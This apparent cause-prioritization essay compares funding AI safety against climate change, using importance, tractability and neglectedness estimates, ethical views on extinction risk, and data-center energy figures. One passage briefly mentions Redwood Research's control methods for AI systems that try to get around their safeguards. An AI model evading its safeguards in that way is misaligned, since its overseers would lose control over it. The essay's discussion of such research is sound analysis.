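A $1 million grant illustrates the same point. Suppose donors already give $600 million to AI safety and $12 billion to climate work, and that 1% more money would remove 0.1% of either risk. The grant would raise AI safety funding by 0.17% and remove 0.017% of a 10% risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 60,000. Spent on climate work, it would raise funding by 0.0083% and remove 0.00083% of a 0.1% risk, which lowers the chance by 1 in 120 million. The assumption that 1% more money removes 0.1% of the risk is invented, so neither result is reliable alone, but the first is 2,000 times the second whatever percentage is used, as long as it is the same for both risks.

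The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They made no forecast for climate change in the tournament, so this comparison uses Ord's 0.1%. AI is then 3.8 times as important, and multiplying by 1 for tractability and 20 for neglectedness gives 3.8 × 1 × 20 = 76. Replacing one estimate cuts AI's lead by a factor of 26, to 3.8 points, just below the gap at which 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking.

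Climate work would rank above AI work only if it were more than 2,000 times as tractable on Ord's figures, or more than 76 times as tractable on the superforecasters'. For example, if doubling climate philanthropy removed a tenth of the climate risk, climate would rank higher only if doubling AI safety funding removed less than 0.005% of the AI risk on Ord's figures, or less than 0.13% on the superforecasters'.

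### What the inputs mix together

Ord's climate figure covers any existential catastrophe to about 2120, while the superforecasters' AI figure covers only extinction to 2100. The 76 to 1 ratio therefore understates AI's priority, since it leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control for good. Comparing only extinction risks, with 80,000 Hours' estimate of less than 1 in 1,000,000 for climate change, would give more than 76,000 to 1. Raising that climate estimate to about 1 in 10,000, to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it, gives 760 to 1.

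The climate funding figures are from 2023 and the AI figures are from 2024. With the latest totals from the *AI safety funder bulletin* and ClimateWorks, the ratio falls from 20 to about 6.5–10.

| Estimate of AI risk | Importance ratio | Funding ratio | AI's lead per dollar | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 6.6 |
| Superforecasters | 3.8 | 20 | 76 | 3.8 |
| Ord | 100 | 6.5–10, for 2026 | 650–1,000 | 5.6–6.0 |
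| Superforecasters | 3.8 | 6.5–10, for 2026 | 25–39 | 2.8–3.2 |

With the latest funding, a donor who trusts the superforecasters faces roughly what 80,000 Hours describes as a close call, while a donor who trusts Ord still sees a large gap.

The comparison also needs to count the same kinds of spending on both sides. Dividing the $2 trillion of climate finance by $600 million of AI safety donations gives a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1, and multiplying that by Ord's factor of 100 would wrongly put AI over 300,000 times ahead.

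An analyst can use total investment for both problems, but must then re-estimate tractability. Doubling climate philanthropy adds about $15 billion, while doubling climate finance adds $2 trillion, which would solve far more of the problem. Switching from philanthropy to total finance makes climate change look about 130 times less neglected, but if a donated dollar and an invested dollar do equal good, it also makes climate work 130 times as tractable, so the two changes cancel. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who are trying to solve the problem, and accounts for everything else in the solvability score.

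A similar mismatch can arise between importance and neglectedness. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations, warns against measuring the importance of a broad problem and then counting only the money spent on one way of tackling it. Ord's 10% covers everything that might go wrong with unaligned AI. If government regulators and company security teams also reduce that risk, donations are a fraction of the relevant effort and the 20 to 1 ratio makes AI look better than it should. The climate total has gaps too, but donors and researchers have been counting climate money for much longer.

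### Why existing money lowers the value of new money

The method includes neglectedness because people tend to do the easiest and most useful things first. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* compares this to picking low-hanging fruit. Mass immunization of children, for example, is extremely cost-effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of the immunizations they can reach, so a new donor may find few children left to immunize cheaply.

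The formula fits best when returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so a dollar added to the $1 billion field does a thousandth as much as a dollar added to the $1 million field. Dividing by current spending makes exactly this adjustment.

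In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why many fields should behave in roughly this way. He assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that these vary in difficulty by several factors of ten, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. Researchers who start with the easiest would solve ten with the first $10 million, ten more with the next $100 million and the last ten with the next $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about the same progress.

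He then checked what happens if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In a model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, a unit of effort added after 1,000 units achieved about a quarter as much as one added after 200. Logarithmic returns would predict a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because few problems were left and the effort was more concentrated. He concluded that the logarithmic approximation is reasonable in the middle of a field's development and less reliable near its beginning or end.

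*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives some evidence of logarithmic returns in drug approvals, in the way costs fall as industries gain experience, and in the history of research. People can count results in these fields, but nobody has a comparable series for existential risk, so applying the pattern to AI safety means assuming that AI safety resembles drug discovery in this respect.

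*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points to a gap in the usual argument, because diminishing returns alone don't make the neglected problem the better use of money. Suppose the first $1 million spent on one disease saves 1,000 lives and the tenth million saves 200, while the first million spent on another disease saves 50. The tenth million spent on the first disease still saves four times as many lives as the first million spent on the second. Neglectedness is only informative when the problems are otherwise similar, so the 2,000 and the 76 depend heavily on the assumption of equal tractability.

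Returns can also rise before they fall. Feng describes an S-shaped curve, on which early money achieves little, later money achieves a lot, and returns decline only once a field matures. The main example is solar power, where factories and grids need large investments before they pay off and each installation makes the next one cheaper. Solar produces only about 7% of the world's electricity, so Feng thinks its fast growth is just starting and that a rule favoring neglected technologies such as geothermal power could lead to too little investment in solar.

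This is a good argument against treating solar as finished, but it's less clear that it favors donations to solar. Investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, was $386 billion in the first half of 2025, so even a $100 million gift would add only about 0.03%. Returns would have to rise very steeply with scale for that gift to do more good than the same amount given to a smaller field.

A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives COVID-19 vaccines as another exception. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would barely have improved the chance of vaccinating the world, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a big difference. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, and says they should drop it when they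 learn more. AI safety work could have a similar threshold, for instance if a safety method were useless until it worked on the most capable systems. The next dollar would then do less by itself than the formula predicts, but it could still be worth spending if it brought the field closer to the threshold.

The formula holds in all of these cases because it is an identity, true for any returns curve. If returns are rising, a 1% increase in resources solves a larger share of the problem, which raises the tractability ratio. People assume logarithmic returns only when they treat tractability as the same at every level of funding, or the same for two problems.

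### How different can tractability be?

80,000 Hours' solvability points cover a range of 10,000 to 1, but *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that the real range is narrower. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve the same 10%. Most solvable problems would be more tractable than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would need only one doubling to be solved completely, and few problems that easy remain unsolved. The tractability of most problems would therefore vary by a factor of about 100.

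On that rule, no plausible difference in tractability overturns Ord's 2,000 to 1, or even the 650 to 1 that the latest funding figures give. The superforecasters' 76 to 1 is just within the range that tractability could overturn, and 25–39 to 1 is well within it. A funder who accepts the superforecasters' estimate can't decide on importance and neglectedness alone, and has to look at what the money would do.

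The rule fails when a problem can't be solved even in principle, or when nobody has a plan of attack, and AI might be such a case. In the comments, one person recalls Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, saying that the institute saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. Another cites Luke Muehlhauser, who has made AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, as saying that almost all the projects he looks at in that area are as likely to do harm as good. If half of a field's work cancels the other half, its tractability can be close to zero even if it gets little money.

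Those views are several years old, and they describe the worst case for AI. Coefficient Giving lists projects that have had visible results since then. Percy Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now use before new models are released. Redwood Research developed methods to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get around its safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute has taken up the same research. This is evidence that money can buy work that other institutions want. However, the examples come from the funder that paid for them, and nobody has measured how much the work lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

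Climate work has better evidence of progress, since policy and cheaper technology have cut projected warming by about 0.7°C. But that progress mostly came from public and private investment, which is more than a hundred times larger than philanthropy. Doubling donations would add less than 1% to climate finance, whereas doubling AI safety donations would roughly double the outside effort to make AI safe. Unless climate donors can influence how other people spend money, assuming equal tractability probably favors climate change.

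Tractability also differs between money and people. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested treating a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. If funding grows ninefold while staff numbers stay the same, effective resources grow only threefold. With logarithmic returns, an extra worker is then worth as much as before, because the additional money per worker exactly offsets the crowding. The 2026 surge in AI safety funding may therefore have lowered the value of another donation without lowering the value of another researcher.

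### Should funders estimate the effect of a dollar directly?

John Halstead, whose climate report put the direct risk of extinction very low, thinks people overuse the framework. He argues that an analyst has to know how much good an extra dollar does to fill in all three ratios, and someone who knows that doesn't need the ratios. One of his examples is Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. Matheny didn't have to know how much the world already spent on asteroids or assume diminishing returns.

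Halstead would keep a simpler version of the method as a first pass. Funders would compare the size of each problem with the money it gets, then consider whether other factors, such as political opposition or the need for many countries to cooperate, are strong enough to change the ranking. He would not add up scores, because that suggests more precision than the inputs have. When the stakes are high, he wants funders to study the actual projects, for example by asking whether technical research on AI safety can make progress at all.

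80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where data exist. In health economics, for example, researchers can compare the cost of a year of healthy life across treatments. It says such estimates are extremely hard to make for political campaigns, where conditions keep changing, and for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Most AI safety grants fund one or the other. A guess is also easier to check in parts. A grantmaker may have no idea what $1,000 does for AI safety, but can make a sensible guess about what a field of 1,500 people might achieve if it doubled in size.

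Halstead and 80,000 Hours mostly disagree about how often direct estimates are too hard to make. Halstead accepts the framework in those cases, and 80,000 Hours doesn't rely on its scores alone. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* supports Halstead on the comparison of AI with climate change. It recommends the framework for narrow problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and advises more caution as problems become broader and less alike. A sensible check on the 76 to 1 ratio would be to estimate the cost-effectiveness of one good AI project and one good climate project separately and see whether the result favors the same cause.

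### Does neglectedness count for too much?

*Against neglectedness* raises several objections to giving neglectedness the same standing as importance and tractability. One technical objection is that the formula breaks down when nobody works on a problem, because any contribution is then an infinite proportional increase. This matters little in practice, because 80,000 Hours assumes a minimum of $1 million and people already work on both AI and climate change.

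A more serious objection concerns problems where the work brings benefits only once it is finished. Eradicating a disease is one example, and building safe AI may be another. If success takes a fixed amount of work, the last hour is worth as much as the first. Returns don't diminish, so the number of people already working on the problem makes no difference.

Cotton-Barratt answers this objection by pointing out that people seldom know how much work a problem requires. Suppose a solution to AI safety is equally likely to cost $100 million, $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. Raising total spending from $100 million to $1 billion adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and the next $9 billion adds only another 25. The expected return to each dollar therefore falls as spending rises, even though the problem has a single finish line. The objection holds only for problems whose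 difficulty is known in advance, and AI safety isn't one of them.

The post also questions whether earlier money went to the best projects. Of 76 animal charities in a Wikipedia list for Britain, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which the post treats as by far the most important problem in that field. In climate work, some campaigners spend money promoting nuclear power and others spend money opposing it. Both count toward the climate total, but their efforts partly cancel out, and good opportunities may remain. This is a fair reason to discount the total, but about 85–90% of climate philanthropy would have to be useless to offset the whole funding ratio of 6.5–10.

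Personal ability may matter more than any of this. The post argues that a few unusual people solve a large share of problems, so an engineer who could transform battery storage shouldn't move to AI just because fewer people work on it. 80,000 Hours partly addresses this by awarding points for personal fit. In the comments, its representative accepted that such objections probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but did not think they reverse it. The representative added that 80,000 Hours already believed the gap was narrower than its scores imply.

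### Should the comparison be with what a problem needs?

Climate advocates often say that a problem is neglected until it has enough money to be solved, however much is already being spent on it. The world invests about a third of the $6.2 trillion a year that the Climate Policy Initiative estimates it needs, and emissions have not started to fall. On this view, telling people not to work on climate change because others already do is like turning away recruits in a war because the army already has soldiers.

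If neglectedness is measured against need, the three ratios no longer multiply to good done per dollar. Suppose two equally harmful problems have $50 each, and fully solving them would cost $100 and $200. The $200 problem counts as more neglected, since it has a quarter of the money it needs and the other has half. But if progress is proportional to spending, another dollar solves 1% of the $100 problem and only 0.5% of the $200 one. Measuring against need therefore gives problems a higher score for being expensive.

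*Everything is neglected* argues that almost every cause gets less than it should, so a shortfall doesn't set any one cause apart. A donor has to compare each cause with the other places the money might realistically go. Nobody knows how much AI safety needs, and an estimate could be many times what it gets now.

The size of the shortfall does affect tractability, because a problem with a great deal of work left usually has many good projects left too, so returns should fall more slowly. *Against neglectedness* predicts that returns would fall much faster for eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, than for building a sound system of global governance. Climate change is more like global governance. A funder who accepts this should raise the tractability estimate for climate work without changing the spending figure. The war analogy is also right about the total effort,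 though not about the next donated dollar.

### Can a donor move public money?

The best case for climate philanthropy may be that it can improve how governments spend their much larger budgets, instead of paying for solar panels itself. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of moving $1 billion of public money from useless climate projects to good ones. On average it moves $50 million, or 50 times what it cost. A crowded field is then attractive because there is so much money to redirect. *Neglectedness is overrated* adds that support can build on itself, as when each new protester makes a demonstration harder for politicians to ignore.

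A factor of 50 is larger than AI's lead of 25–39 on the superforecasters' figures and the latest funding, but far smaller than its lead of 650 or more on Ord's. However, the assumption of equal tractability already counts what AI campaigners can achieve in the same way. To close the gap of 25–39, climate donors would need that many times as much leverage as AI donors, who also pay for policy work. Coefficient Giving has funded think tanks to study how governments might enforce rules on AI chips, and it says that progress in AI has made politicians more willing to listen.

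Climate policy has larger and better established public funding, which gives campaigners more money to redirect but also means more lobbyists on every side. AI law is newer, so a small group may have more influence over the first draft of a law than it would over an energy subsidy that has been revised many times. Feng thinks that money for a little-known field is also more likely to attract other donors, while money for a popular one is more likely to duplicate what others would have given anyway. Coefficient Giving describes a version of this in AI safety, where many groups want only a minority of their budget to come from their main donor, so a dollar from someone else can bring in roughly another dollar from that donor.

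Estimates of leverage are easy to inflate. If five foundations each helped to pass a $1 billion climate law and each claims credit for the whole sum, they claim $5 billion in total. The tractability ratio should use how much one foundation's grant changed the chance of the law passing, which in most cases nobody has tried to measure.

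## How far does the ranking depend on future generations?

Ord's estimates put AI 100 times ahead of climate change on importance because they count only the risk of existential catastrophe. Most of the harm that scientists expect from climate change is not existential. Warming will almost certainly kill millions of people without causing human extinction. Whether a small chance of extinction outweighs that harm depends largely on how much weight a funder gives to future generations.

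### Why extinction counts for so much

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. 80,000 Hours notes that if only people alive today count, killing everyone is only about 1% worse than killing 99%. But survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity could last for as long as the Earth stays habitable.

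*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates that loss. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, it has room for at least 10^16 (ten million billion) more lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's estimates reach 10^52 lives if people settle other parts of the universe and minds can run on computers. Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* used the size of that future to argue that making technology safe matters more than developing it quickly.

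By this arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, about 120 times the 83 million heat deaths that Bressler's model projects for 4.1°C of warming. Climate change's rank would then depend mainly on its tiny chance of causing extinction rather than on its far more probable death toll.

Bostrom assumes that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person would exist anyway. The last assumption is the most disputed. Someone can believe that people should avoid harming future generations but have no duty to create them. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly for those who die, while greenhouse gases harm people who will be born in the next century and later. Caring about future generations can therefore be a reason to rank climate change higher.

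Some longtermists who accept Bostrom's assumptions still reject "maxipok", his rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-run future have a similar expected value.

### Counting only people alive today

A funder can leave out future generations by counting only expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive today. The table does this for three threats, using the median forecasts for 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It also shows totals that include disasters killing at least a tenth of humanity but leaving survivors, counting each as 820 million deaths.

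| Threat | Extinction only, superforecasters | Extinction only, specialists | With smaller catastrophes, superforecasters | With smaller catastrophes, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 million | 250 million | 45 million | 320 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 6 million | 45 million | 40 million | 105 million |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 million | 80 million | 7 million | 100 million |

Counting only extinction, the superforecasters' figure for expected deaths from AI is only slightly higher than the 10–25 million heat deaths that Bressler's results imply under current policies. If famine, floods and disease tripled the climate toll, it would match or exceed the superforecasters' figure for AI. The specialists' figure would still put AI well ahead.

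Even if climate change is expected to kill more people than AI, the next dollar can still do more good if spent on AI risk. Suppose climate change will kill 75 million people and AI 30 million in expectation. Donors give roughly 6.5 to 10 times as much to climate work, so if the two problems are equally tractable, another dollar would do about 2.6 to 4 times as much good if spent on AI risk. That difference is small enough that a good climate project could do more good per dollar than an average AI project.

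Counting disasters that leave survivors, as well as extinction, matters most for nuclear weapons. On the superforecasters' median forecasts, it raises expected deaths from nuclear weapons from a fifth of those from AI to almost as many.

Few people alive today will live to 2095, so a disaster then would mostly kill people who are not born yet. Counting only people alive today would lower the death totals for both AI and climate change. It would probably lower the climate total more if powerful AI arrives within a decade or two, because heat deaths rise as the planet warms.

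A person who dies of cancer in 2040 can't die in an AI disaster in 2060, so multiplying the probability of that disaster by today's whole population overstates the expected toll. Past emissions have already caused warming that will kill people whatever donors do now, so climate philanthropy could prevent only some of the expected climate deaths. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for prioritizing AI risk over climate change, since heat mostly kills old people and extinction would kill people of every age.

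### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter. They use the method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. Agencies estimate what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, often from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, and convert that into a value for each life saved. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

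Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which he thinks humanity would probably survive. That gives a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. After allowing for the 6.45% of Americans who will die of something else in that decade, they put the average American's chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years at about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

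They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. Their cost estimates add up to about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They then work out the benefit to Americans:

- They assume the package cuts the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
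- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- They assume that all the costs come now and all the benefits in ten years, and discount the benefits by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

Even the last figure is higher than the cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

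The cut of 0.1 points is a judgment. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which is only a thirtieth of the starting estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is smaller would find a cut of that size harder to accept. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause is about 0.13% a decade, so the package would have to remove nearly half of it, although disasters that kill 5 billion people must be more likely than extinction. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth up to $32 billion a year, and the measures would cost less than that.

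This argument supports spending more on AI safety but does not put AI first. About $300 billion of the $320 billion would go to biosecurity and at most $10 billion to AI. The package also leaves out climate change. US agencies have assessed climate change with a similar tool, the social cost of carbon, which estimates the harm done by each extra ton of carbon dioxide. Under President Biden, that estimate included harm to people in other countries, while Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only Americans. Counting people worldwide would make preventing catastrophes look much more valuable.

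Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should use cost-benefit analysis in politics because the argument from the size of the future could justify policies that voters would reject, such as heavy taxes and cuts to Social Security and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on that argument, and that longtermists could still persuade the public to pay for extras such as refuges. Their objection applies less to a private foundation, which can spend its own money on refuges without voters' consent.

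### Does a dangerous world make survival worth less?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the higher people think the risk of extinction is, the less reason they have to expect a long future. His simple model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of human life at a 20% risk per century and nearly a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1%.

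Suppose donors cut this century's risk by a tenth and have no effect on later centuries. If the risk falls from 20% to 18%, humanity's chance of a future worth five centuries, counting this one, rises by two percentage points, a gain worth a tenth of a century. If the risk falls from 2% to 1.8%, the chance of a future worth fifty centuries rises by 0.2 points, which is also worth a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut improves the odds more, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and in this model the two effects cancel.

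The value of eliminating this century's AI risk therefore depends only on AI's share of the total risk. Eliminating it is worth about 38% of a century of human life on the superforecasters' medians, 50% on the experts' and 60% on Ord's estimates. Ord's estimate of AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters', but in this model the resulting values differ by less than a factor of two. A century at today's population contains roughly 10 billion lives, so even 38% is nearly 4 billion lives, more than 40 times the heat deaths Bressler estimates at 4.1°C. The future matters far less in Thorstad's model than in Bostrom's, but eliminating AI risk still ranks above preventing climate deaths if failing to create a life is as bad as losing one.

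Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also disputes Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many longtermists now put it at 15–20%, so the change that looks tiny in Bostrom's calculation would be enormous.

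Thorstad then corrected a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined a $250 billion program that cuts biological extinction risk by 1%. Their three models gave costs from about 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century and assumed that the program worked only in the present century. This raised the range to $250 to $3.1 million, all above the roughly $100 at which the best global health charities save a year of life. With a background risk of 1% per century, the range was $13 to $150,000, and the program beat those charities in only one of the three models.

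A high background risk of extinction also lowers the value of climate action whose benefits come late. The Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government, discounted future harm by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of human extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which a greater danger of extinction makes societies less patient and so weakens their incentive to prevent either extinction or warming.

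### Could the danger be temporary?

Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction could have enormous value if the danger is high now but will soon fall and stay low, an idea known as the time of perils. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
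|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so sharply. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety, much as they spend more on controlling pollution. The danger in this model comes from consumption, which fits climate change, but Thorstad objects that the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology itself,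 and that new safety technologies can bring risks of their own.

*High risk, low reward* does not assess the possibility that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) treats AI as a one-time risk because people who survive the arrival of superintelligent AI may not face that risk again, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous every year. It puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%, which it acknowledges is a subjective judgment. *x-risk agnosticism*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, suggests that people might settle around stars too far apart for one disaster to reach them all, or that safe AI might become better at stopping attacks than attackers are at launching them.

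These possibilities give AI an advantage over the other threats beyond its probability. If AI is developed well, it might make every later century safer, whereas preventing a nuclear war this century leaves the same danger in the next.

Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that the time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely to be true. In the table's best case, a 10% cut in risk is worth 160 centuries. A 1% chance that this case is right adds 1.6 centuries of expected value, 16 times what the same cut is worth in Thorstad's simple model. The argument fails only if the chance is far below 1%, or if equally large possible harms cancel out the expected gain.

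One commenter on Chappell's post objected that giving a very long future a 10% chance means being nearly certain of surviving each distant century, which also seems overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection, because the future can be vast even if the risk in each century falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries already survived.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar reply. It supposes a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first, which makes preventing extinction 100 times less valuable. This reduction hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people. One commenter answered that the case for AI safety would then rest on AI removing every other risk, which many funders would find much less attractive. Another noted that larger payoffs are usually less likely.

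Chappell is right that we can't dismiss a model just because it is probably wrong, but nobody can check whether the chance of lasting safety is 1% or one in a billion. A funder who trusts such guesses should rank extinction risks far above everything else. A funder who doesn't can still use the calculation that counts only people alive today, which gives AI a much smaller lead.

In a discussion of Thorstad's critique among 80,000 Hours staff, Arden, then the organization's website director, concluded that reducing existential risk was still very valuable but probably not "astronomical", so it could not replace every other consideration. The case for prioritizing AI risk also depends on AI being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that because many longtermists see AI as the main existential risk this century, doubts about AI risk weaken the case for longtermism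 and make climate change, poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

### The argument from justice

All these calculations add up deaths or years of life but leave out who caused the harm, which is the starting point of the justice argument for climate action. Rich countries have emitted far more greenhouse gas per person than poor ones, and the world's poorest people will suffer most from the warming. On this view, rich countries owe poor ones deep cuts in emissions and help with the damage, just as a factory owner who poisons a village's well owes the villagers clean water. The owner can't settle that debt by giving the money to a distant hospital, even if the hospital would save more lives.

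An economist can give extra weight to losses suffered by poor people, but that corrects for inequality, not responsibility. Thorstad mentions duties of repair as one reason someone might put present obligations before the welfare of people in the far future. Such a duty doesn't depend on whether warming could end civilization, so estimates of extinction risk can't refute it.

The duty is strong for the government of a rich, high-emitting country or a foundation built on an oil fortune, and weak for a donor in Kenya. It favors climate work that helps people already harmed, such as helping farmers in poor countries cope with drought, over projects that would do as much for the climate but nothing for those people. It sets a minimum rather than a full ranking, so a government that has paid what it owes still has to decide how to divide the rest of its budget between climate change, AI and everything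 else.

Justice can also be a reason to spend on AI safety. A few companies are exposing everyone to a danger that most people never agreed to, and their founders and investors may owe the public protection from it. Many of the largest AI safety donors made money from those companies, so they may have a duty to fund AI safety even if another cause would save more lives. But the harm behind this debt is less certain than the harm behind the climate debt, since climate change is already hurting people and an AI catastrophe may never happen.

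## Will AI slow climate change or speed it up?

Rankings of global threats usually treat AI and climate change as separate problems, but data centers add to the world's emissions, and AI tools could help other industries cut theirs. Most of the figures on both effects come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

The figures are mainly in terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity and gigatonnes (Gt) of emissions. A TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year, and the world used about 28,600 TWh in 2025. A Gt is a billion tonnes. The world emitted 58.4 Gt of greenhouse gases in 2025, counted as the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would cause the same warming.

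### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024 and about 1.7% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026. Data centers built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity than the year before, but probably accounted for less than a third of the total. The rest ran other online services, such as email and banking, so attributing all data center electricity to AI overstates how much AI uses.

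The IEA projects future use in four cases:

| Case | What it assumes | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | AI spreads slowly, and local limits and power shortages delay building | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |
| High Efficiency | As much demand for AI as in the Base Case, but leaner models and hardware | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Base | Chip makers' expected shipments and known shortages | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
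| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster and the shortages ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |

The cases differ little in 2030 because shortages limit how much anyone can build. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

Data centers account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand that the IEA expects by 2030. In mid-2026, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecast that demand would grow by 3.6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025. Factories, electric vehicles, air conditioning and appliances also add to that growth. In the United States, where demand should rise by almost 2%, data centers are one of the three main causes.

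Cooling is a much bigger source of new energy demand worldwide than AI. In its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA expects cooling to account for more than 40% of the growth in energy demand by 2035, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). Hotter summers are one reason, so warming will probably add more to energy demand than AI will.

### Coal, gas and emissions

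Coal supplies about 30% of the electricity that data centers use, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The IEA expects renewables to meet nearly half of data centers' additional demand up to 2030, and gas and coal to meet more than 40%. By 2030, gas would supply over 130 TWh more a year to data centers in the United States, and coal would supply nearly 90 TWh more to those in China.

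These shares describe the power stations that physically supply data centers. Technology companies often cite their contracts for renewable power instead. They signed about 40% of all such corporate contracts in 2025, and data center companies now hold contracts equal to almost half of what the sector consumes. But a data center with a contract for solar power still draws on gas or coal plants at night. The contract cuts emissions only if it pays for a solar farm that nobody would have built otherwise.

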